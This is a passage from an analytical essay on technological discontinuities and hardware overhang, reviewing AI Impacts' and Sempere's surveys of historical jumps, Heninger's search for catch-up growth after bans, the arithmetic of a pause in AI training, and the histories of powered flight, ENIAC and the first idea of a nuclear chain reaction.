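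The figures for clear jumps of more than a century of progress are more reliable. Ten events caused such jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). They made up 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend and 14% of its total progress. So even in trends that people had picked for looking abrupt, about 86% of the progress, on average, came in smaller or less clear steps.

### Ten clear jumps

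*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Sorting them by cause, as in the last column here, takes some judgment.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Decision to build something very large |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New input for an old idea |
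| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Decision to build something very large |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New input for an old idea |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Decision to build something very large |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | New input for an old idea |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | Decision to build something very large |
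| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | Discovery |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | New input for an old idea |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Discovery |

Four of the jumps came mainly from a decision to build on an unusual scale. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and needed frequent barrel replacements, but it could shell Paris from 75 miles away and frighten the people there. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. This resembles overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, which is how far builders could quickly go if they wanted to.

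Such jumps did not always lead to further progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Egyptian pyramids grew from Djoser's 62.5 meters to 146.5 meters within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The George Washington Bridge was a better investment, since it crosses to New York at a very busy point. It also relied on a new theory that long bridges could have much thinner decks than engineers had thought, so one could list it under discoveries instead.

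The jump in superconductors followed a surprise in basic physics. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists believed that a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. This was only modestly ahead of the trend, but physicists hadn't expected it from that type of material. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Anyone who understood why the first ceramic was surprising had about a year's notice of the jump.

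The telegraph cables are better examples of a latent idea, because people already used the telegraph on land but lacked a working cable across the ocean. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, which would have taken more than a week by ship. A ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the first cable was a big jump only for short messages. It failed after about a month.

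### A threshold on a second measure

With the intercontinental missile, steady progress on one measure produced a jump on another. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to reach a certain distance. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile fired at the best angle covers a distance *R* at an average horizontal speed of

√(*gR* / 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles or so of the shortest Atlantic crossing, this gives about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's rough estimate. A slower missile would have fallen into the sea. An aircraft had set a record of 288 knots for the crossing in 1945, so the first missile to get across was bound to be far ahead.

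Rockets could therefore improve smoothly for years without affecting the Atlantic record, then beat it many times over once their range was long enough. The same happened with planes, which had been gaining speed more quickly than ships but could not fly across the Atlantic until 1919. Neither jump required a sudden advance in rockets or planes. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump.

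An AI system could follow this pattern if one of its abilities improved steadily but stayed useless until something else, such as its reliability, reached the level that users need. Forecasting such a jump would require knowing that level. The missile was an easier case because the distance it had to cover, the width of the Atlantic, was already known.

Many jumps also marked the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor record went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, and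 when a latent idea finally gets the input it needs, the new growth rate may matter more than the initial jump.

### Which measures jump

How often a measure jumps depends a good deal on how much of a technology's purpose it covers. AI Impacts found by far the most jumps in single features of products, such as the size of ships and the span of bridges.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Steps over ten years | Steps over a hundred years | Trends with any step over ten years |
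| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 32 | 81% |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 4 | 13% |

This makes sense because a builder can push one feature very far by sacrificing the others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did. It is harder to improve overall performance this way, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The researchers tried to measure value with costs included for only three trends, and none of them jumped. But Grace warns that these trends were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

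Some famous inventions were undramatic on the broader measures. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Penicillin seems not to have been much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it, though it was far less unpleasant. The previous drug had replaced mercury, and doctors had also begun treating patients by deliberately infecting them with malaria. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress.

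For AI, these results suggest that a score for one narrow ability is more likely to jump than the total economic value of AI systems. They are less reassuring about safety, because one ability can be enough to do serious harm.

### The missing first entries

AI Impacts treats its rates as a rough upper bound for similar technologies because of how it chose its trends. The true rates could be higher, since the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

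A bigger difficulty for the hardware-overhang argument is that AI Impacts did not test data points that had fewer than two earlier points for comparison. An idea that becomes workable often creates something nobody has measured before. The first telegraph had no earlier telegraphs to be compared with, and the first human-level AI might likewise be the first entry on some important measure.

AI Impacts calls this possibility "starting high". The first aeroplane, for instance, was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built inch-wide flying machines before it. AI Impacts replies that if the first version of a technology matters, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that already existed. If AI suddenly gained a new trait that transformed the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit would jump too.

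The survey's cases support this reply. The first ocean cable showed up as a jump in the speed of messages, and the atomic bomb as a jump in the power of explosives. But the reply depends on someone choosing the right broad measure and having data for it. AI Impacts concedes that it may have systematically failed to look properly at very broad measures affected by unusual technologies.

### Sempere's 50 technologies

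In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped. Nineteen plausibly had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that Sempere called big.

AI Impacts' standard was stricter, and Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass it, or four of the 50 technologies (8%). An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two surveys had eight technologies in common, seven of which Sempere had listed as big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all of them clear jumps of more than a century's progress. At a rate of three in seven, about five of Sempere's 12 would pass, or 10% of the whole list. Eight cases are very few, as Sempere pointed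 out, but 8% to 10% is a more plausible rate for an ordinary technology than AI Impacts' 32%.

Sempere's judgments are easy to dispute. The transistor is one of the 12 because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible, yet Sempere grants that MOSFETs were worse than rival transistors in their first years. Printing is also one of the 12, and Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, the table behind the survey, attributes Gutenberg's success to a hardware overhang. Sempere's explanation was that printers had developed their methods for Chinese, which has thousands of characters, and that the methods became far more efficient when used for the Latin alphabet. A reader later objected that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's type-casting method had no Chinese precedent. Europe also had cheap paper from water-powered mills.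 Sempere then marked the overhang explanation as probably wrong.

The table also gives a rough idea of how many jumps AI Impacts could miss by leaving out first entries. Three of the 12 big jumps came at the beginning of a technology: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. However, AI Impacts did catch nuclear weapons by comparing them with chemical explosives.

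For 11 of the big jumps, Sempere counted the years from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to the jump. The wait averaged 88 years and ranged from 13 to 163, so Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, clear jump at some point to about 30%, and put the yearly chance at perhaps 2% if one is going to happen. Sempere says this adjustment came from forecasting experience, not a principled method.

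Even if Sempere's 30% estimate is right, it covers a jump at any point in the history of AI. The overhang argument depends on a jump around the arrival of human-level systems, which a critic of the estimate thought much less likely. The critic also expected fewer surprises in a field where so many people are already looking for improvements.

A jump through spending alone, like that of the *Great Eastern*, would also be hard to achieve in AI by this measure. One reader of Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. That 10,000-fold increase would equal slightly under four years of progress at the rate AI computing had grown in the years before, or about six and a half years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Both figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

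Another reader thought it was almost useless to ask whether progress was continuous, because specialists can find a smooth curve behind nearly anything afterwards. European ships improved gradually, but this did not protect the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to treating a smooth trend as safe, but trends are still useful for testing the overhang argument, which is about the technology itself.

### The search for catch-up growth

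Heninger used AI Impacts' data to look for a different pattern, in which a clear trend pauses and rapid growth then returns the technology to the old trend. Heninger also searched the Performance Curve Database, a Santa Fe Institute collection whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and the quantity produced over time. A case counted as a precedent only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery. Among several hundred graphs, Heninger found one partial match, the land speed record.

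Progress on that record stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work. According to Lobner's *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories*, John Cobb raised the record to 394.196 miles per hour in September 1947, and there was no significant progress for the next 16 years. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Craig Breedlove passed 400 miles per hour in a jet car in 1963. He then competed with Art Arfons for the record, and by the end of 1965 he had also passed 500 and 600.

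AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the record's growth at 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car's record in 1964, and at 164 miles per hour a year from then through 1965. Even with this faster growth after a stall, the record did not quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and then it stalled again. After an earlier pause, growth had resumed at about the old rate, so the record did not catch up to its previous trend.

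Much of the delay may also not have been a pause. The war ended 18 years before Breedlove's first record, and for most of those years people could not buy a jet engine. This looks more like an old idea waiting for an input, with an invention lag of about five years once the engines were on sale. The rules caused some trouble too, because the car-racing federation required a record car to drive its wheels, and Breedlove's had only three wheels and a jet that pushed it along. In December 1964 the governing bodies finally agreed to recognize any vehicle that ran on wheels. Heninger notes that land speed has little strategic or economic importance, and that somebody might have built a jet car earlier if it had more.

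Optical fiber fits the expected shape better. Its bandwidth-distance product, which combines how much data a cable carries with how far, rose steadily, stalled, and then climbed rapidly back to the old trend. The fourth generation of fiber needed three significant design changes at once, while most generations needed only one, so it came later and brought a bigger improvement. No outside event caused the stall. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years, which is the result its method gives when a technology catches up completely.

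Particle accelerators had a similar history. Each main design improved quickly and then ran into diminishing returns, until a new design took over. Heninger doesn't count either technology as a precedent for an AI ban, which seems right. They are still relevant to AI because they show that a field can slow down for its own technical reasons and then speed up when the missing changes arrive.

### Bans on alcohol and limits on nuclear power

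Bans that governments later lifted should be the best test of a pause overhang, but Heninger found only one to examine, the US prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries went on making alcohol, so American producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less afterward, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The case is weak evidence either way, because repeal came during the Great Depression and brewing has no input that improves as fast as computer chips.

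Heninger compares expectations about AI overhang with expectations about deregulating nuclear power. US reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. Advocates now say that looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten. If they reasoned as people do about AI overhang, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and predict that costs would fall by a factor of a million.

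The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but Heninger fitted that trend to only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and agrees that it probably would not have continued for so long. A reader of the essay added that the materials alone would cost far more than a millionth of today's price. The example also can't show what happens when a restriction ends, because it compares two predictions.

Television, which Heninger does not discuss, may be a better case. According to Sempere's table, work on it was banned during the Second World War and picked up faster afterwards. The table gives no growth rates, so this is only a lead to follow up.

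Heninger's result is weaker than the several hundred graphs suggest. Most technologies have never had a pause imposed from outside, so their graphs cannot show whether catch-up follows one. Heninger reports that many trends had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is some evidence against catch-up, but does not count these cases or separate them by cause. The search shows that clear examples of pause overhang are hard to find. Measuring how often catch-up happens would require a list of pauses imposed from outside, with growth rates before and after each one.

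### Why catch-up might be rare

One explanation, which Heninger calls speculative, is that bans seldom end completely. When a temporary ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry has usually become weaker. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms). Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules have stayed tighter than before the halt.

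Heninger also cites a study of close votes in US state referendums, which found that about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later and that the other 60% or so had ended within a few decades. Reversals are therefore not especially rare. If a ban never ends, there is no overhang to worry about, but we can't infer from this what happens when one does end.

Another explanation is that new technologies depend on investors' hopes. A ban suggests that the technology may not be profitable, so investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. Money might return quickly afterwards, but skilled people would take longer. The Atlantic telegraph partly supports this. After the first cable failed in 1858, its promoter Cyrus Field could not raise enough money to try again until 1864. Yet the second cable was still a very large jump, so a loss of confidence can delay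 progress without making the eventual jump small.

Heninger also doubts that the input would keep improving at the same rate. Jet engines improved regardless of car racing, which was a negligible part of their market. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI should also slow chip development. This argument has probably become stronger since Heninger made it in 2023, given the view that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030.

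### Objections from Heninger's readers

One reader was puzzled that Heninger's examples all looked like good cases of overhang, yet Heninger drew the opposite conclusion. Another argued that nuclear power has a real overhang, since engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster. Heninger answered that the examples resemble overhang but differ from it in important ways, and that the essay had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like it. This reply addresses the suspicion that overhang is everywhere, but not quite the point about reactors, that catch-up can be real but slow and incomplete.

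Another suggested example was the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the main powers between the world wars. The US Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945, and aircraft had improved greatly while navies were building few large ships. Heninger found what seemed to be overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval specialist then persuaded Heninger that the data were unreliable, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. A navy's size also depends mainly on how much its country decides to spend, and the United States would have built many ships during the war even without a treaty.

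The objection most specific to AI takes up Stein-Perlman's question of whether progress comes mostly from know-how or from compute. One reader suggested that many technologies depend mainly on research, which a pause stops, while AI may depend on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. If so, most of Heninger's cases are poor guides to AI, and the closest match is the land speed record, where the engine was the limit.

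Heninger's point about demand for chips is a partial answer, but how well it holds depends on the kind of pause. A ban on training better models would not stop people from using existing ones. If that use kept growing, companies would still have a reason to buy chips and build data centers, and they could use that hardware for training once the ban ended. Another reader proposed a test for other technologies, which was to find inputs whose prices fell sharply when a patent expired and see how quickly their users' output grew.

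### What a pause in AI could store up

Suppose all labs stop training new models for five years and that compute sets the pace of progress. If their budgets stay flat and chips double in performance per dollar every two years, the labs return with about 5.7 times as much compute. At the old growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, that is only about 1.2 years of progress. If investors instead keep expanding data centers at the old rate, the labs return with almost 1,200 times as much compute, enough for the full five years of progress. Better algorithms could add to the progress in either case if researchers kept finding them in small experiments.

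The size of the overhang therefore depends less on the length of the pause than on investment during it. A pause that also limited data center construction would create a much smaller overhang. Even if AI caught up completely afterward, it would be no further ahead than without the pause, but people would have less time to adjust to each new system.

Heninger concludes that, if a ban were lifted at all, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, but that overhang is plausible enough to consider. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. It gives little reason to assume that progress would fully catch up after a pause, but there are too few comparable pauses to rule this out, and none involved an input growing as fast as compute. The 2026 proposals to pace AI development would carry much less of this risk if they led only to short delays, since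 even at 4.1-fold growth a year, compute rises by only about 42% in 90 days.

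## Powered flight, the electronic computer and the atomic bomb

People who disagree about whether AI will advance in a sudden jump disagree partly about which past technologies it resembles. In a 2021 discussion among the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, aeroplanes, rockets and almost everything else, and took Yudkowsky to be predicting something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily point to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane as to the atomic bomb as an example.

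Aeroplanes, computers and atomic bombs all began as latent ideas, but they waited for very different lengths of time:

| | Powered flight | Electronic computer | Atomic bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea stated | 1799, by George Cayley | 1837, by Charles Babbage | 1933, by Leo Szilard |
| Last enabling input | Light engine, about 1893 | Vacuum-tube switching circuit, 1918 | Discovery of fission, 1938 |
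| First useful version | 1905 | 1945 | 1945 |
| Wide use | About 1915, by armies | About 1965, by businesses | About 1950, by US forces |
| Waiting time | 94 years | 81 years | 5 years |
| Invention lag | 12 years | 27 years | 7 years |
| Diffusion | 10 years | 20 years | 5 years |

The dates of the last inputs are the least certain entries, because each depends on a judgment about what was really missing. For all three technologies, another reasonable choice would change the intervals a great deal.

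### A century of waiting for an engine

Most early designers of flying machines copied the flapping wings of birds, which provide both lift and forward thrust. In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley separated the two in a design engraved on a silver disc, with a fixed wing for lift, paddles for thrust and a tail for steering. He later built gliders, one of which carried a person across a valley in 1853. But steam engines were much too heavy for powered flight, and his own attempts to build a lighter engine failed.

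Other inventors tried steam anyway. Clément Ader's machine left the ground in France in 1890 and traveled about 50 meters at a height of a few inches. Hiram Maxim built a much larger one in England a few years later. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright reported that an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, had lifted itself and kept up 30 to 40 miles per hour, but failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

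The engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wright's lecture with figures on how quickly engines had become lighter. His figures fit well with what the Wrights asked for a year later. Orville Wright recalled in *How We Made the First Flight* that the brothers wrote to engine makers in late 1902 asking for a motor that produced eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
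| --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotive, 1886 | 200 | 8 |
| Lightest steam engine, 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| The Wrights' request, 1902 | 25 | 66 |
| Light gas engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 | 110 to 130 |
| Lightest steam engine, 1901 | 10 | 164 |

The power-to-weight ratio of the best steam engines rose sixfold in 15 years, or about 13% a year. At that rate, it would have passed the Wrights' requirement in about 1893. This date is interpolated from only two points, and quoted weights for steam engines sometimes left out the boiler or the water. But it fits with Maxim's experiment and with the unmanned steam-powered model that Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew for more than half a mile in 1896.

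The Wrights' first powered flight, on December 17, 1903, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. Their longest flight that day was 852 feet. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour and cover 24 miles, so 1905 is a better date for the first useful version of the airplane.

### Engine power or control

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to argue about when transformative AI might arrive. He imagines a debate in the late nineteenth century. An optimist says that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build a flying machine within a few years of having engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. A skeptic answers that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, that feathers may matter in unknown ways, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce a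 bird.

Kokotajlo guessed that the optimist was right, and then had a research assistant collect data on old engines. The first flights came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

The argument for AI adds two steps. The first is that a surplus of the key input makes the design problem easier. With an engine a hundred times as powerful, the Wrights could have flown a much cruder design, though Leonardo da Vinci's machine still would not have flown. The second is that evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even when a crude one would do. Aeroplanes are useful even though they use far more energy than birds and cannot flap. So a list of things that brains do and AI systems can't is almost no evidence that AI is far away, unless someone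 also shows that one of those things is both necessary and slow to achieve. Kokotajlo's equivalent of bird muscle is a neural network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo considers flight only weak evidence for this and would like to know whether other machines with a biological counterpart followed the same pattern. The engine data are also incomplete. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, perhaps twice that of its engine, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. These errors probably matter little because engine power improved so much.

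It matters more that bird muscle is a landmark and not a requirement of physics. The engine power that an aeroplane needs in level flight, per kilogram of the whole aircraft, is

power per kilogram = *g* × *v* / (*E* × *η*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* is the speed, *E* is the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's drag, and *η* is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into thrust. Doubling *E* halves the power needed. Raising *η* from 50% to 75% cuts it by a third. The Wrights worked on both. They tested small wings in a wind tunnel, and they designed the propeller as a rotating wing. Modern tests put the efficiency of their 1903 propellers at 75% or more. The engine they needed was therefore lighter on power than the one a less careful designer would have needed, so there was no single level at which engines became good enough.

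Wilbur Wright thought engines were no longer the obstacle to flight. In his 1901 lecture, he divided the problem into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and treated the first two as largely solved. He said the age of flying machines would have arrived once somebody worked out balance and steering. Chanute agreed that stability had to be solved before anyone put a motor on a flying machine, although engineers had earlier seen the motor as the great obstacle.

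Earlier pilots had controlled gliders by shifting their bodies. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides this way before a fatal crash in 1896, but Wright estimated that they added up to only five hours in the air over five years. Other designers hung the weight far below the wings. The Wrights explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that such a machine swings like a pendulum, which ruins its stability. The brothers instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and put a movable surface in front to steer up and down.

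They tested this on gliders, which they first flew as kites. The 1900 glider responded well, but it showed that they knew less about wings than they thought. In a wind of about 25 miles per hour, it could carry a person only when tilted nearly 20 degrees, while the published tables implied that about 3 degrees would be enough at 21 miles per hour.

Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, confirms that the brothers considered power secondary and put off work on the engine. They began designing one shortly before Christmas 1902, almost as soon as they had written to the manufacturers. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, recalled that they sketched each part on scrap paper instead of making proper drawings. The engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower, no better than the gas engines Chanute had described two years earlier. Since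 a bicycle shop could build an adequate engine in a few months, the lack of one was not what was delaying flight by then.

Langley's full-size aeroplane of 1903 had a much better engine than the Wrights', with nearly four times the power for its weight. The engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 208 pounds, or 4 pounds per horsepower. The aeroplane still crashed into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The crashes show that a better engine wasn't enough, but they don't prove that control was the problem, because Langley blamed the launching gear.

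The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different periods. In the 1850s, nobody could have made a useful powered flight without a lighter engine, however well they understood control. By the 1890s, Maxim failed because he had not solved control. People could have worked on control at any time after Cayley, since gliders needed only wood, cloth and a hill. If they had solved it earlier, flight would probably have come about ten years sooner. Kokotajlo is right that engines set the earliest date, but the actual date also depended on know-how that better engines did not automatically bring.

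Real rotorcraft also give less support to the idea that extra power makes design easy. More power gave engineers more designs to choose from, but they still had to find a way to control each one. To show what a surplus of power would allow, Kokotajlo sketches a simple craft with a rotor at each tip and a small propeller for steering. Practical helicopters appeared only in the late 1930s, when engines were roughly ten times as powerful for their weight as the Wrights'. Small drones with several fixed rotors are closer to his sketch, but they had to wait for electronic sensors and processors that could correct their balance many times a second.

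Flight's ten-year delay also produced only a small surplus, about threefold, because engines were improving by just 13% a year. The Wrights didn't use all of it. Flight is a good example of know-how lagging behind hardware, but a poor guide to how large an overhang could become when the input grows as fast as compute.

### Smooth airspeed and a jump across the Atlantic

Once aeroplanes worked, their speed rose fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, so the jump of 310 equaled about 19 years of progress. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

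On another measure, the aeroplane caused one of the largest jumps in the survey. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) tracks how fast a weapon could have crossed the Atlantic. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. Their average speed of 106 knots was 351 years ahead of the trend.

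Both results can be true because the airspeed record compares each aeroplane with earlier aeroplanes, while the Atlantic record in 1919 compares an aeroplane with ocean liners, whose best speed was about 26 knots. Liners had been gaining roughly a fifth of a knot a year, so the aeroplane's extra 80 knots equalled centuries of progress at that rate.

The Vimy was not fast for an aeroplane. Its 106 knots is about 122 miles per hour, and the official airspeed record had already reached 127 in 1913. The advance in 1919 was in range, which neither record measures.

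The jump also mattered less in practice than its size suggests. AI Impacts counted any vehicle that could have carried weapons, whether or not it did, and until the late 1950s its data are the same as for passengers. Alcock and Brown's bomber crossed with extra fuel in place of bombs. Ships continued to carry nearly all passengers, and airlines did not begin regular transatlantic aeroplane services until 1939. A measure of speed multiplied by weight carried would probably have shown no jump for aeroplanes in 1919.

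AI Impacts also noticed that shipping companies tried harder than airlines to set records for crossing the Atlantic. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial prize for the fastest liner, and their records rose in many small steps. The fastest subsonic crossing by an airliner, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965, so somebody could perhaps have set that record much earlier. This weakly supports the view that jumps are more common on measures that receive less attention. The airlines' lack of interest would also explain some of the smaller jumps in the aviation period, such as Concorde's 19-year jump in 1973.

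### Babbage's computer and the vacuum tube

Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine in 1834 and had a fairly complete description by 1837. It was to be a general-purpose computer made of gears. One part would store numbers and another would do arithmetic. Punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, would give the instructions, and the machine could repeat a series of steps or follow one of two sets of steps depending on a result. Babbage built only fragments of it.

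Poor metalworking can't fully explain the failure, though it is often blamed. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine for producing mathematical tables. The builders kept to the precision that nineteenth-century workshops could achieve, and the section worked. But the Analytical Engine would have been much bigger and more expensive, and not very fast. Babbage expected it to take three minutes to multiply two 20-digit numbers.

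Electrical relays offered another way to build a computer. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Inventors developed it in the 1830s, the same decade as Babbage's design, and telephone companies were using large numbers of relays by the early twentieth century. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a programmable computer that used more than 2,000 relays and took about three seconds to multiply. The Harvard Mark I, which went into use in 1944, combined relays with rotating mechanical counters.

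ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced these moving parts with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. It began doing useful work at the end of 1945.

| Operation | Harvard Mark I | ENIAC | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.3 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 1,500 |
| Multiplication | 6 seconds | 0.0028 seconds | Over 2,000 |
| Division | 15.3 seconds | 0.026 seconds | About 600 |

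AI Impacts did not include computing speed in its survey of jumps, but ENIAC's jump would almost certainly have passed the ten-year mark. A 2,000-fold increase is about 11 doublings, so earlier machines would have had to double in speed about once a year for ENIAC to be less than ten years ahead of the trend. They had not improved that fast, and the Mark I even took longer to multiply than the Z3 had three years earlier, although it handled longer numbers.

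Even for these two machines, the size of the jump depends on the operation. ENIAC's advantage was more than three times as great in multiplication as in division, because it had special circuits that multiplied by looking up products in a built-in table, but it divided by repeated subtraction.

The jump looks smaller still on the job for which the Army ordered ENIAC, calculating the paths of artillery shells. ENIAC calculated a 60-second trajectory in 30 seconds, over 2,000 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator, who needed about 20 hours. But the Army already had the differential analyzer, a mechanical device that represented quantities by the turning of shafts, and it took about 15 minutes. ENIAC was more accurate than the analyzer and about 30 times as fast, but setting it up for a new problem meant rearranging cables and switches, which could take days.

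Which input counts as the last missing one matters more for the computer than for flight. If relays were enough, the waiting time was close to zero and the invention lag was about a century. A determined builder could probably have made something like the Z3 decades earlier. But few people knew Babbage's design well, and engineers had no general method for turning logic into switching circuits until the 1930s. There was also much less demand for very long calculations before the Second World War.

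If a useful computer had to be far faster than a person with a desk calculator, the vacuum tube is the better choice of enabling technology. Crawford takes this view, which implies a long wait. Lee de Forest invented the three-electrode tube in 1906, and in 1918 William Eccles and Frank Jordan devised a circuit in which two tubes could store one binary digit. The invention lag from that circuit to ENIAC was 27 years.

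Most of ENIAC's speed came from using tubes instead of relays, not from improvements in tubes during those years. A relay has to move a piece of metal, which takes a few thousandths of a second. A tube only has to change a flow of electrons, and ENIAC worked on a cycle of a hundred-thousandth of a second. Much of that advantage was already available in the 1920s to anyone who could keep thousands of tubes working together, so this is a real case of hardware overhang.

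Keeping the vacuum tubes working was the hard part. If a tube lasts 3,000 hours on average, a machine with 18,000 tubes will lose one every ten minutes, which is too often to finish a long calculation. Eckert ran the tubes well below their rated power, and the engineers avoided switching them off. Eventually ENIAC lost about one tube every two days, equivalent to an average tube life of more than 800,000 hours. As with control in flight, part of what was missing was knowledge of how to use technology that people already had.

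ENIAC was also not the first electronic calculating machine. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built one with about 300 tubes by 1942, though it never worked reliably. British codebreakers were using Colossus, with about 1,600 tubes, in early 1944. So engineers increased the number of tubes in stages, and the large jump in arithmetic speed came at the end. Colossus remained secret for decades, so ENIAC would have looked more sudden to most people at the time than it was.

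### From the chain reaction to the bomb

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, thought of a way to release the energy of the atomic nucleus on a large scale. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each of those could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would keep doubling. After 80 doublings, about a trillion trillion nuclei would have reacted, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

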